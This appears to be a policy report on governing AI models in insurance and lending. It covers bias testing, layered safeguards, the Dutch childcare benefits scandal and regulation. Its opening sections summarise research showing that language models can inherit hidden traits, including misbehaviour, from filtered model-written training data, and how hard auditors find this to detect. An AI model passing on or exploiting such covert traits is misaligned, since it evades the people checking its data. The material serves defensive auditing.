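People can at least look at the columns of a table, but language models learn from text, and firms increasingly train or adapt them on text that another model wrote. Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested whether such text can carry a trait that nobody can see in it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the experiment, in which a model instructed to love owls wrote out sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy then picked owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Models trained to misbehave also passed on their misbehaviour through numbers.

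Gisler and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, rephrase a thousand sentences unrelated to animals while instructed to love one animal. A second model removed any version that changed the meaning. After training on the remaining sentences, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano chose dolphins 19 points more often than a copy trained on rephrasings by a model without the instruction. The gap was 11 points for eagles, but small or not clearly present for three other animals. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. A person who read every sentence in this training set would have found nothing to object to, and might have expected the opposite result.

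*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect is fragile. In the open models tested, it disappears when training adjusts all of a model's internal numbers. It appears with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less computation because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. The effect also depends on the model's standing instructions. In one test, a model named wolves in about 50% of its answers after training when given its usual instruction, compared with 13% without the instruction and 9% before the training.

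A bank or insurer that adapts a ready-made chatbot may well use LoRA, a common method because it takes relatively little computing power. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that subliminal learning is usually absent when training adjusts the whole model instead. They also found that it grows stronger with more training data, the usual remedy for a model that behaves oddly. Since a trait learned this way may show only under certain instructions, a firm should test its chatbot with the exact instructions it will use with customers.

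If reading the data doesn't work, an auditor could try to trace a behaviour back to the examples that caused it. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three methods that estimate how much each piece of training data contributed, regardless of its content. They tested preferences for three animals in each of three open models. The best method removed a significant part of the effect when the researchers blocked individual words or digits from the training, and less when they dropped whole examples. But the results were inconsistent. In one model, the method separated the responsible data much better for a preference for dogs than for elephants, and the researchers couldn't say why. The auditor also has to name the behaviour before tracing it, so a firm can't use these methods to find a bias it hasn't thought of.

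Most of these experiments concern favourite animals. It is unclear how easily a bias against, say, claimants with foreign names would be passed on in the same way, and a firm's own data probably contain many more obvious biases that deserve attention first. Still, the results limit what a firm can conclude from finding nothing wrong in its training text. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data come from and testing the model that produced them. A firm could do the first by noting in its record of data collection which model wrote any artificial text and what instructions it was given.

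### When the firm buys the model

All of this assumes that the firm has the training data, which a firm that buys a language model usually doesn't. IAIS notes that intellectual property often keeps insurers from assessing how a provider processed its data, both for credit scores and for the large general models behind chatbots. The buyer can manage the data it adds itself, but it doesn't control how the rest was collected and prepared, so it can only check the results.

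The expert group wanted insurers to hold bought data to the same standards as their own, and to avoid using it for high-impact purposes if the seller isn't open enough about its methods. Few buyers of a language model could meet that standard today if providers keep their training data secret. The group advised insurers that go ahead anyway to carry out their own checks rather than rely on contract clauses alone.

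Contracts can still give the buyer some of the information and control it lacks. IAIS suggests terms under which the vendor discloses the sources of its training data, allows regular independent audits, commits to a level of performance and follows a set process for updates. In their 2023 model bulletin, US state insurance regulators add a duty for vendors to cooperate with regulators' inquiries, and they expect insurers to use their audit rights. But IAIS also notes that a few providers may dominate the market. A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small insurer will probably get the standard contract.

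Outside audits suit small buyers better, because one auditor's report can serve many customers and the vendor doesn't have to show its data to all of them. The auditor can check whether the vendor removed duplicates, documented its sources and tested for bias. But the experiments with numbers and paraphrases suggest that even an auditor with full access to the text couldn't promise that it contains nothing undesirable.

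A firm can test a model on its own cases without anyone's permission. Suppose an insurer uses a language model it bought to recommend whether to pay small claims. It can run 500 closed claims through the model, then run them again with only the claimant's name changed to one that suggests a different ethnicity. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the insurer should also rerun the claims with nothing changed. If 20 recommendations change when the claims are identical, about half in each direction, and 45 change with the new names, 35 of them from "pay" to "refuse", the model is probably reacting to the names.

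Such a test finds only the biases that the insurer thought to test for. Changing a name leaves the claimant's address, job and writing style unchanged, and the model may infer ethnicity from those. The insurer therefore also needs to compare live recommendations across groups, although missing data and small numbers make this harder. It can test for errors by comparing the model's recommendations on closed claims with the decisions of experienced handlers, but those decisions may also be biased.

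The results hold only for the version the insurer tested. Vendors update their models, and a new version may treat the same 500 claims differently. The insurer therefore needs a contract that requires the vendor to announce changes to the model early enough for the insurer to run the claims again before they take effect.

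## Why a single measure is not enough

Tests on closed claims, data checks and staff reviews all miss some errors. IAIS therefore expects responsible use to come from a combination of measures, within a business culture that treats customers fairly. But a second measure adds almost no protection if it misses the same errors as the first, though it can add a lot if it catches them.

### Holes that line up

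James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medicine, compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, so an organisation layers several defences, and an accident happens when the holes in all of them line up for a moment. Some holes are slips by the people doing the work, such as a clerk who types £15,000 instead of £1,500. The others, which Reason called latent conditions, come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, such as a target that gives each reviewer two minutes per file.

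Extra defences help only if they have different weaknesses. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two or more defences fail for the same reason. In 1983 a three-engined Eastern Air Lines jet lost oil from all its engines because mechanics had fitted the same part to each one without its rubber seals. The crew restarted one engine and landed safely. The plane was designed to survive losing one engine, but its extra engines gave little protection against a mistake repeated on all three.

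### What a second measure adds

Suppose, for illustration, that a system would make 500 errors if nobody checked anything. Data checks alone would prevent 300 of them, and reviewers alone would catch 350. (The example ignores correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn, which can undo much of the benefit.)

If the two measures fail independently, reviewers catch 70% of the 200 errors that the data checks leave, so 60 get through. But the two may catch many of the same errors. Suppose reviewers would have caught 290 of the 300 errors that the data checks prevent, but catch only 60 of the other 200. Then 140 errors get through. Reviewers alone would have let through 150, so paying for the data checks as well spares the firm only ten errors.

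| How far the two measures overlap | Reviewers would catch, of the 300 that data checks prevent | Reviewers catch, of the other 200 | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 150 | 200 | 0 |
| Independent | 210 | 140 | 60 |
| Mostly the same errors | 290 | 60 | 140 |
| As much as possible | 300 | 50 | 150 |

Separate tests of the two measures would give the same results in every row, 300 and 350, so the firm couldn't use them to tell whether it will end up with no errors or 150. It has to test reviewers on the errors the data checks missed. In the third row, reviewers catch 70% of errors overall but only 30% of those.

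Some overlap is likely because some errors are easier to spot than others. A reviewer would notice the £15 million debt that a range check flags, but could miss the mistyped £15,000 debt that the check also misses. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar idea in 1986, when some engineers hoped to make software safer by running several versions written by separate teams. They had 27 programs written independently to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

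A weak measure that catches errors the existing measures miss can be worth more than a strong one that catches the same errors they do. Suppose the firm in the third row adds a check that finds only 100 of the original 500 errors, but all 100 are among the 140 that now get through. That leaves 40, fewer than in the independent case. Asking applicants to confirm the firm's figures on them might be such a check, because they know what they owe.

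### A fraud score that confirms itself

EIOPA's Consultative Expert Group on Digital Ethics warned that a fraud-scoring model trained on biased records can stay biased even if a person investigates every claim it flags.

An insurer receives 1,000 claims from a minority and 1,000 from the majority, and 50 in each group are fraudulent. Its handlers have time to investigate 200. In the past they checked minority claims more closely, so the records show more fraud in that group, and a fraud score based on those records selects 160 minority claims and 40 majority ones. The handlers judge every file correctly and find fraud in one in ten, so they catch 16 cases in the minority and 4 in the majority.

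The investigators accuse nobody wrongly, but they have investigated 144 honest customers in the minority and 36 in the majority. The new records show four times as much fraud in the minority, although the true rates are equal. If the insurer trains its next scoring model on those records, the bias will continue and may grow.

The handlers can't correct this, because they never see the claims that the score passes over. Comparing the success rates of investigations doesn't help either, since the rate is 10% in both groups. The expert group suggests judging a fraud model by whether investigators agree that the flagged claims deserved a closer look, and this model would pass. The experts do warn that relying on a team's opinions can bring in its biases, and they want insurers to test fairness separately from accuracy.

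The insurer can investigate some claims at random, without using the score. If it checks 200 random claims from each group, it should find about ten frauds per group, give or take three. That result would contradict the records, but the check would trouble several hundred mostly honest customers, so the insurer would do it rarely.

The expert group is less consistent about explanations. One chapter requires a fraud model to give investigators enough information to understand why it flagged a claim. Another accepts low explainability, because a person always has to prove the fraud. Events in the Netherlands support the stricter chapter.

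### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare, up to 96% for the poorest families. It pays in advance and settles the exact amount later. From 2011 politicians pressed for stricter action against fraud, and the pressure grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them there and collected benefits in their names. In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, started using a "risk classification model" to choose which applications its staff should check.

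The most detailed official account of the model is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The tax authority trained the model on past applications that it had judged correct or incorrect. The resulting scorecard gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare, and the points determined a risk score between 0 and 1. Each month the 100 applications with the highest scores went to staff for a manual check.

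Staff couldn't see which indicators had produced a score, so Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the model a black box. But once trained, the model was a table of points, much more like an insurer's tariff than a neural network. The tax authority could have printed the main reasons for the score on every file without losing accuracy.

One of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The data protection authority had proof of its use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said it had been used since 2013. According to the director of the benefits department, not being Dutch raised the risk score but could not make it high without other indicators. Eligibility depends on nationality, but also on residence permits and registration with a municipality, which the model did not use. The data protection authority found the indicator unlawful and discriminatory,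 and suggested one that combined all three.

A high score could delay a family's payments and lead to requests for more evidence. Amnesty International reports that a missing signature or a late contribution was then enough for the tax authority to reclaim everything and stop future payments. Poorer families had received more, so they had to repay more. Officials labelled parents as fraudsters, and if such a parent owed more than €3,000, officials assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, which ruled out repayment in instalments. Some families lost their homes. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

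The tax authority had most of the safeguards that an organisation might point to, at least on paper.

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Review by staff | Staff saw the flagged file but not the reasons for its score |
| Data checks | Nationality left the model only when retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors |
| Records | No documentation existed of training before March 2016, and an employee had deleted the results of searches by nationality |
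| Reasons for the people affected | Officials refused to tell parents what was wrong or missing |
| Appeals | Until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted that a small error could cost a family its whole benefit |
| Outside supervision | In 2017 the tax authority denied using nationality to select people for checks, and corrected this only in 2019 |

Several of these failures shared a cause. The tax authority had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs. Reviewers, investigators and managers all worked for an organisation that needed to find fraud, so an extra reviewer from the same department would probably have changed little. The court's failure had a partly separate cause, a strict reading of the law, but it affected families in the same way.

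The model wasn't the only source of discrimination. After a report about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, staff retrieved the data of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. A team investigating organised fraud sometimes looked up the model's scores to add to its reports, though the tax authority denies that the team chose its cases that way. So staff and the model were spreading the same suspicion, when each should have been a check on the other.

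It is unclear how much harm the model itself did. At 100 files a month, it would have flagged 1,200 a year, too few to account for most of the families. However, the tax authority also said it checked nearly everyone with a score above 0.8. Amnesty International presents the model as a small part of a scandal in which harsh rules and ignored warnings also caused harm.

Explanations, too, depend on someone being willing to act on them. Reviewers who saw that nationality had raised a score might have objected, but staff who searched for Ghanaians on their own initiative might not have minded, and the professionals in Italy and Germany followed a model that visibly favoured men. The reasons would have been more useful to parents, journalists and the data protection authority, who could have used them to challenge the tax authority years earlier.

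The Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). The responsible state secretary had accepted the authority's conclusions, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), though the government later told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports a further fine of €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

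Wrongly accused parents are entitled to at least €30,000. The government hopes to finish compensating them by the end of 2027, according to a letter to the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal). It repeated this aim in March 2026 in answers to the upper house (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

Doubts remain about the tax authority's other software. In October 2025 the campaign group Bits of Freedom discussed an investigation in which the data protection authority questioned whether many of the tax authority's algorithms were lawful. The group's article, *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service*, reports that the tax authority thought talk of illegality was exaggerated. In May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline on the NL Times topic page *recipients of childcare benefits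 with dual nationality*.

### Habit, blame and decay

A firm that relies only on reviewers may not notice when they stop checking. If they approve 98% of a model's outputs, that could mean the model is very good or that the reviewers are approving everything that doesn't look absurd. To tell which, the firm needs a check outside the review, such as planted errors or a count of successful complaints.

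When something goes wrong, the reviewer is the obvious person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for its failures, even when the operator had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and its makers.

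A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 illustrates the danger of relying on a single safeguard fairly well. An Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had recently cut its test crews from two people per car to one, and it had switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was at fault, but so were the people who had removed the second crew member and the emergency braking, which left one person to do the work of all three.

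The same could happen to a claims handler who approves an opaque model's refusals. The handler's name is on the decision, although somebody else chose the model, withheld its reasons and set a target of 60 files a day. Recording who made those choices takes very little effort and partly solves the problem.

Measures also become less effective over time, even if nobody changes them. Take the insurer that lets a neural network move the GLM's price by at most 10% either way. If repair costs rise by 25% and nobody updates the GLM, a policy that should cost £625 still has a GLM price of £500. The network may learn the right price, but the cap holds it to £550, so the insurer undercharges by £75 even though the cap works as designed. IAIS suggests regular retesting and automatic alerts for large changes in the data. It adds that firms could define the results they expect before they see the actual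 ones.

People can also lose skills when they rely on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop. But a firm that relies on its underwriters to take over when a model fails should worry if they haven't decided a case unaided for two years.

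### The case against more layers

Each extra measure costs money, and the more it overlaps with the others, the fewer additional errors it removes. If the data checks in the example cost £50,000 a year, the firm pays about £560 for each error they remove when the measures are independent, but £5,000 when they mostly catch the same errors. A small insurer might reasonably decide that £5,000 is too much and spend the money on a simpler model.

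Another objection to using several safeguards is that the people responsible for one may become careless because they rely on the others. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument in 2004 about plans to put more guards at nuclear sites. Guards may relax because they assume a colleague is watching, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected. Sagan also pointed out that adding guards raises the chance that one of them is a thief.

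Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared people who monitored an automated flight task alone with people who monitored it in pairs. Pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the automation failed to flag, and just as likely to follow a wrong instruction from it.

Good data checks may even make reviewers worse at catching errors, because fewer errors remain to be found. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff search luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Later work suggests that this happens mostly because people become more reluctant to say "yes" when targets are rare, which also leads them to raise fewer false alarms. A lender's reviewers who reacted the same way would wrongly overturn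 fewer decisions, but they would also miss more of the errors that harm applicants.

These findings are a good argument against adding layers by default, but a weaker one against layers that work in different ways. Skitka and colleagues gave both people in a pair the same screens and the same job. A price cap, by contrast, works the same whether or not a reviewer is on duty, and an applicant who checks the figures on file has good reason to look closely. To offset the effect Wolfe and colleagues found, firms can also plant errors in the queue so that reviewers see them more often.

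### Why bought language models are the hardest case

Suppose an insurer buys a language model to read claim files of about 60 pages. The model summarises the file, recommends paying or refusing, and gives its reasons. A claims handler reads the summary and approves the recommendation. The insurer can point to an explanation, a human reviewer, and the vendor's promise that the training data are sound.

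Now suppose the model overlooks a doctor's letter on page 41. The summary and the reasons omit the letter, and the recommendation is wrong. The three texts are consistent because the same model wrote them, so the handler has no reason to suspect a mistake. The insurer can't look for the cause in the training data, because the vendor keeps it secret.

Explanations, data access and human review are weak here for related reasons. The model is too complex to trace, so its written reasons may not match what it did. The vendor controls the data and the code, and IAIS notes that this limited access can also make human oversight less effective, since reviewers know less about where the model is likely to fail. One remedy that IAIS proposes, asking the vendor for more reassurance, also depends on the vendor.

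A second language model can check the first, but it may make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. A second model is still worth having because it will catch some mistakes, but the insurer shouldn't multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both models will be wrong.

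Fraudsters can also use generative AI to fake the evidence that reviewers rely on. IAIS warns that they can now generate a picture of a car with damage it never had. Using an opaque model to estimate repair costs seemed safe because an assessor could check the estimate against the photographs, but a convincing fake would fool both the model and the assessor. Insurers could catch the fake by sending someone to look at the car, at least for large claims.

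Customers also lose a layer of protection if many insurers buy from the same vendor. Someone wrongly turned down by one company can usually try another, but this doesn't help if the others run the same model. IAIS treats concentration mainly as an outage risk and wants insurers to have tested plans for switching to another system or to manual work. A shared error could do more damage than an outage because it is harder to notice.

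The insurer's best measures here are independent of the model and its vendor. For a random sample of claims, handlers can open the original file and decide the claim before reading the summary. Ordinary software can check that every passage the model quotes appears in the file and list any documents the summary doesn't mention, which would have included the doctor's letter. The insurer can also compare refusals and successful appeals with the figures from before it bought the model.

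### Choosing measures that fail differently

A firm can start by listing what each measure needs to work, such as certain data, certain people, enough time, and perhaps a supplier. Where two measures need the same thing, the firm should ask what would happen if that thing failed. The table applies this to the insurers and lenders in the earlier examples.

| Measure | What it depends on | What gets past it | A partner with a different weakness |
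|---|---|---|---|
| Review of flagged claims | The score's choice of claims | Bias in which claims it flags | Random claims, investigated whatever their score |
| Automatic data checks | Values that look wrong | A plausible typing error | Applicants who confirm their own figures |
| Cap around the GLM's price | An up-to-date GLM | Rising repair costs | Monthly comparison of prices with claims paid |
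| A language model's summary and reasons | The model reading the whole file | A document it overlooks | Software that lists the documents not mentioned |
| The vendor's assurances | The vendor's honesty and competence | Faults the vendor missed or hid | The insurer's own tests on closed claims |

None of the second measures in the last column is perfect, and some are weak on their own. For example, applicants won't correct errors in their favour. The value of a second measure depends on how many errors it catches that the first one missed, so the firm should test it on those errors.

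American rules for twin-engined planes that fly far from an airport discourage doing the same maintenance job on both engines in one visit. When an airline can't avoid it, different mechanics must work on the two engines, or someone must verify the work separately. A lender could likewise have one team prepare the training data and another write the tests for it, because a team that misses a problem while preparing the data will probably miss it again while testing.

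Shared incentives are harder to avoid, because everyone in a firm has the same employer. A claims department with a savings target may set the model's thresholds, employ its reviewers and handle its complaints, much as the Dutch tax authority did. The firm can at least move one of those jobs to people who don't benefit when it refuses a claim. Complaint handling is a good choice, because customers bring cases that nobody inside the firm selected.

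## How supervisors judge a combination of measures

A firm that has combined its measures sensibly still has to show that together they are enough. EIOPA's Consultative Expert Group on Digital Ethics proposed a three-step procedure for this. The insurer rates the impact of the particular use of AI, chooses measures to match the rating, and then reassesses the risks to decide whether the "mix" of measures is sufficient.

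First, the experts rate how severe the harm could be and how likely it is, then read the overall risk off a grid.

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |
| Medium likelihood | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| Low likelihood | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |

Severity depends on factors such as how many customers the system affects, whether they are vulnerable, whether the law requires them to buy the insurance, and what a failure would cost the insurer. Likelihood depends on how complex the model is, whether it makes decisions automatically, how new the technique is, and how much the insurer relies on outside data or software.

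The insurer sets the weights and may decide that a single indicator is enough for a high rating. This flexibility is sensible because a chatbot and a pricing model can do harm in different ways. But two insurers can follow the procedure correctly and still rate the same software differently, so a supervisor should question the rating before looking at the measures.

EIOPA names the first two steps in its 2025 Opinion. The third appears mainly in the annex, where the last of the eleven suggested records explains how the measures address the risks found in the impact assessment. Neither EIOPA nor IAIS offers a method for weighing one measure against another, so an insurer can't learn from them how much extra review makes up for a missing explanation.

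### Counting the reviewer once

The IAIS lists sixteen criteria for rating an AI system's risk. Nine concern outcomes, such as the kind of decision, the number of customers affected, how easily the insurer can reverse a mistake, and whether a failure would stop it from paying claims. The other seven concern the model and its use, including the quality of the data, how well people can explain the results, how much humans take part in the final decision, and how much the insurer depends on a few suppliers.

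Human involvement and good data are on this list, and they are also the two main measures that may make up for low explainability, so an insurer could count them twice. Suppose an opaque model recommends refusing claims, and the insurer rates the possible harm as medium in severity and high in likelihood, which is a high risk on the grid. Because a person approves every refusal, the insurer then lowers the likelihood to medium and gets a medium risk, which calls for lighter measures. When the supervisor asks about the missing explanations, the insurer cites the same approval again.

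The insurer can avoid this by first rating the system as if nobody checked its outputs. It would take human review into account only in the third step, using evidence of how many errors reviewers catch.

Low explainability itself raises a model's risk rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that model-risk rules therefore make explainability matter more for the models that lack it. This is partly reasonable, because a firm should have to do more before it relies on a model it can't explain. But if a high rating always required a good explanation, no opaque model could pass. A supervisor who accepts other measures in place of a good explanation has to hold those measures to a higher standard when the rating is high.

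To make such judgements more consistent, IAIS suggests question banks, standard sets of questions for supervisors to put to insurers on a topic. US state regulators published something similar for predictive models in 2020, with an appendix on models built from decision trees. The most useful questions require figures, such as "How many wrong refusals did your reviewers overturn last quarter, and how many did they miss?" Fewer insurers will have an answer to that than to "Do people oversee the system?", to which almost every insurer can say yes.

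A question bank with a separate section for each measure would miss any overlap between them, so it also needs at least one question about the whole system, such as which errors would get past every measure and how the insurer knows. Supervisors also have to understand the answers, so the IAIS recommends regular training and suggests that authorities consider setting up centres of expertise.

### Safeguards for a model that performs better

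Pérez-Cruz and colleagues attach more safeguards to the waivers they propose for complex models than the insurance guidance does to its own version.

To justify the complex model, a firm could first compare it with a simpler one in scenarios with substantially different inputs. An opaque lending model might make fewer errors than a GLM on last year's applicants but more when unemployment rises, and a single average would hide this.

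The firm would also test the model often for repeatability and stability, and outside parties would run some of the tests. A model is repeatable if the same input always produces the same output. A pricing network normally passes this test, but a language model can fail because it picks its words partly at random. A model is stable if small changes to the input lead to small changes in the output. For example, a driver's price shouldn't jump by £200 between the ages of 40 and 41. Neither test requires an explanation of the model. But a model that refused every applicant would pass both, so they can't replace a check on whether the outputs are right.

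IAIS adds several tests that also don't require looking inside the system. Insurers can feed it invalid inputs, run it under extreme workloads and keep a collection of rare cases to try on each new version. The collection is probably the most useful of these for an opaque model, because insurers can add every failure that reviewers or customers find.

A circuit breaker, much like the kill switches that IAIS suggests, stops the model, whereas a price cap limits each output. Suppose a lender usually approves 70% of applicants and sets the breaker to trip below 60% or above 80%. It would stop a sudden fault within a day or so. If the approval rate fell by one percentage point a month, the breaker would take most of a year to trip. It would not trip if the model wrongly approved 500 people and wrongly refused another 500, because the approval rate would stay the same. The lender still needs people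 to monitor the results.

For uses that could seriously harm customers or the firm, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest requiring banks to be ready to stop using a model quickly if they find a flaw in it. To do that, a bank has to keep its old model up to date or have enough staff to take over.

Models that set a bank's capital could face a stricter floor. Under Basel III, the international standard for bank capital, a bank's own models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement is based, below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. If the formulas give £10 billion and the bank's models give £6 billion, the bank has to use £7.25 billion. With a floor of 85% (a made-up figure, since the researchers don't propose one), it would have to use £8.5 billion. A floor limits the damage if the model is badly wrong, but it also removes much of the bank's reason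 for building the model, and it doesn't help borrowers whom the same model wrongly refuses.

### How large a gap in explainability

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow waivers only for models with a limited explainability gap, which seems to conflict with the guidance for insurers. IAIS and EIOPA say that other measures can make up for low explainability, and their examples are models that process images, video or text, which are among the hardest to explain. If a "limited" gap means that people can nearly explain the model, the waiver would exclude the models that the insurance supervisors gave as examples.

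The two positions are closer if the gap is the difference between the explanation a use requires and the explanation the firm can give. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want the required level of explanation to depend on how critical the use is, which supports this reading. A network that sorts photographs of damaged cars into folders needs almost no explanation, so its gap is small even though nobody can say how it works. A language model that decided on life insurance applications would have a large gap.

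On this reading, the waiver covers fairly little. Low-stakes uses hardly need it, and very opaque models in high-stakes uses can't get it. It would mostly help in cases in between, such as a model that combines many decision trees and comes with SHAP values that satisfy the validators but not every customer.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that firms set acceptable standards of explainability for each use, but they don't say how to measure the gap. A firm could write such a standard as a list of questions that people will need answered. EIOPA expects insurers to give supervisors and auditors a comprehensive account of how a system works, and to tell customers who ask, in simple language, how it influenced a decision with a material effect on them. An auditor might ask which kinds of photograph the model handles badly, and a customer might ask which damaged parts the estimate covers. The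 gap is then the set of questions that the firm can't answer, which can help it decide where it needs other measures.

### Guidance in six countries

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed national guidance on model risk, most of it for banks, as it stood in September 2025. The guidance differs most on models that a firm buys and can't fully examine.

| Country and text | Treatment of models that are hard to understand |
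|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, 2022 | A firm must not treat a bought model as fit for purpose if it doesn't fully understand it |
| Japan, 2021 | A firm may have to validate a bought model on the best information available |
| United States, 2011 and 2021 | Banks may rely more on outside tests of bought models, and should decide whether a model's explainability suits its use |
| United Kingdom, 2023 | Low explainability makes a model count as more complex, which feeds into its risk rating |
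| Canada, 2023 draft | Validators should make sure that the relevant people can understand the model |
| Switzerland, 2024 | The supervisor looked harder at explainability where firms had to justify decisions to others, such as clients or auditors |

Canada's supervisor published its final guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027.

The American and Japanese texts come closest to the idea of making up for low explainability. The outside tests in the 2011 American guidance are sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs to see how the output responds) and benchmarking (comparing the model with another one). A bank that buys a credit model could do both without seeing the code.

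The rule in the Emirates does not allow other measures to make up for low explainability. Read literally, it would exclude every large language model, since even their makers don't fully understand them. It would also exclude many of the models used by the British firms that told their regulators they only partly understood their AI. But it does give vendors a strong reason to disclose more.

In its principles for AI in finance, Singapore's central bank also says that firms should let customers ask about a decision, appeal against it and request a review. In 2024 it found few established methods for explaining generative AI's output. In November 2025 it proposed broader guidelines on managing AI risks.

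Buyers of general-purpose models in the EU may get somewhat more information than before, because a code of practice for the makers of these models includes a standard form that sets out what they should document. Buyers can use the form to learn what a model is for and how its maker built it, but a bank can't use it to find out why the model rejected a particular customer.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives firms less freedom to trade one measure for another. Its strictest rules cover systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for credit scoring and those that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the rules for these uses to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers start on 2 August 2028.

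| Article | What the provider of a high-risk system must ensure |
|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life |
| 10 | Data that suit the purpose and sufficiently represent the people concerned |
| 11 and 12 | Technical documentation and automatic logs |
| 13 | Enough transparency for the firm using the system to interpret its output |
| 14 | Effective human oversight |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

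A provider has to meet all of these requirements, so it can't make up for unrepresentative data by adding reviewers, or for output that users can't interpret by improving its data. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, using the tools available, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. So a lender can't answer a complaint about transparency simply by hiring more people to look at unexplained scores.

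However, the Act doesn't ban opaque models. Article 13 requires an appropriate type and degree of transparency, which leaves open how much is enough. A lender might argue that SHAP values let its reviewers interpret a credit score. A critic could reply that a different explanation method would give different reasons for the same score, so the reviewers would be interpreting the method rather than the score.

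Article 9 of the Act requires a form of joint assessment, in which the provider considers how the requirements interact and finds an appropriate balance in meeting them. The provider must also judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Because each hazard is judged separately, a provider cannot excuse a serious danger to one group by pointing to small improvements for everyone else.

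Unlike the insurance guidance, Article 9 also ranks measures to some extent. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through the system's design, as far as technically feasible, then control the risks that remain, and finally inform users and, where appropriate, train them. A warning to reviewers is therefore a poor answer to a fault that the developers could have fixed. This order arguably also favours a readable model wherever one performs about as well, because the choice of model is part of the design, but Article 9 doesn't mention this.

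EIOPA's Opinion excludes high-risk systems, so an insurer has to know whether its system is high-risk, which isn't always clear. In April 2026 EIOPA asked for clearer definitions of an "AI system" and of high-risk AI in pricing and risk assessment, according to Mondaq's *Insurance Quarterly Legal And Regulatory Update* (2026). EIOPA also warned of inconsistent supervision if countries choose authorities other than their existing supervisors to enforce the Act. Two authorities could then disagree about whether the same insurer's measures were enough.

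The Act's definition of AI may affect which model an insurer chooses. EIOPA cites Commission guidance that excludes some long-established mathematical methods, such as linear and logistic regression. A life insurer that replaced a simple regression with a neural network might therefore have to meet all the requirements above, not just insurance rules. EIOPA notes that insurance law requires proportionate governance of mathematical models in either case.

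### A model that estimates car damage

A hypothetical motor insurer receives 40,000 damage claims a year. Customers upload photographs, and a neural network that the insurer bought estimates the cost of the repair. The insurer automatically pays the 30,000 claims with estimates under £2,000, and an assessor reviews the other 10,000. The expert group lists estimating repair costs from images among the ways insurers use AI.

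Motor claims aren't on the AI Act's high-risk list, so EIOPA's Opinion applies. The insurer rates the likelihood of harm as high because the network is complex, comes from a vendor and mostly runs without review. It rates the severity as medium because a low estimate can leave a customer several hundred pounds short, but the insurer can correct it later. On the grid, these two ratings make the risk high.

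EIOPA then asks whether there is a suitable alternative. No readable model can assess photographs this well, but human assessors can. EIOPA doesn't say whether they count as an alternative, though the supervisor can at least ask for their error rate on the same cars as a benchmark.

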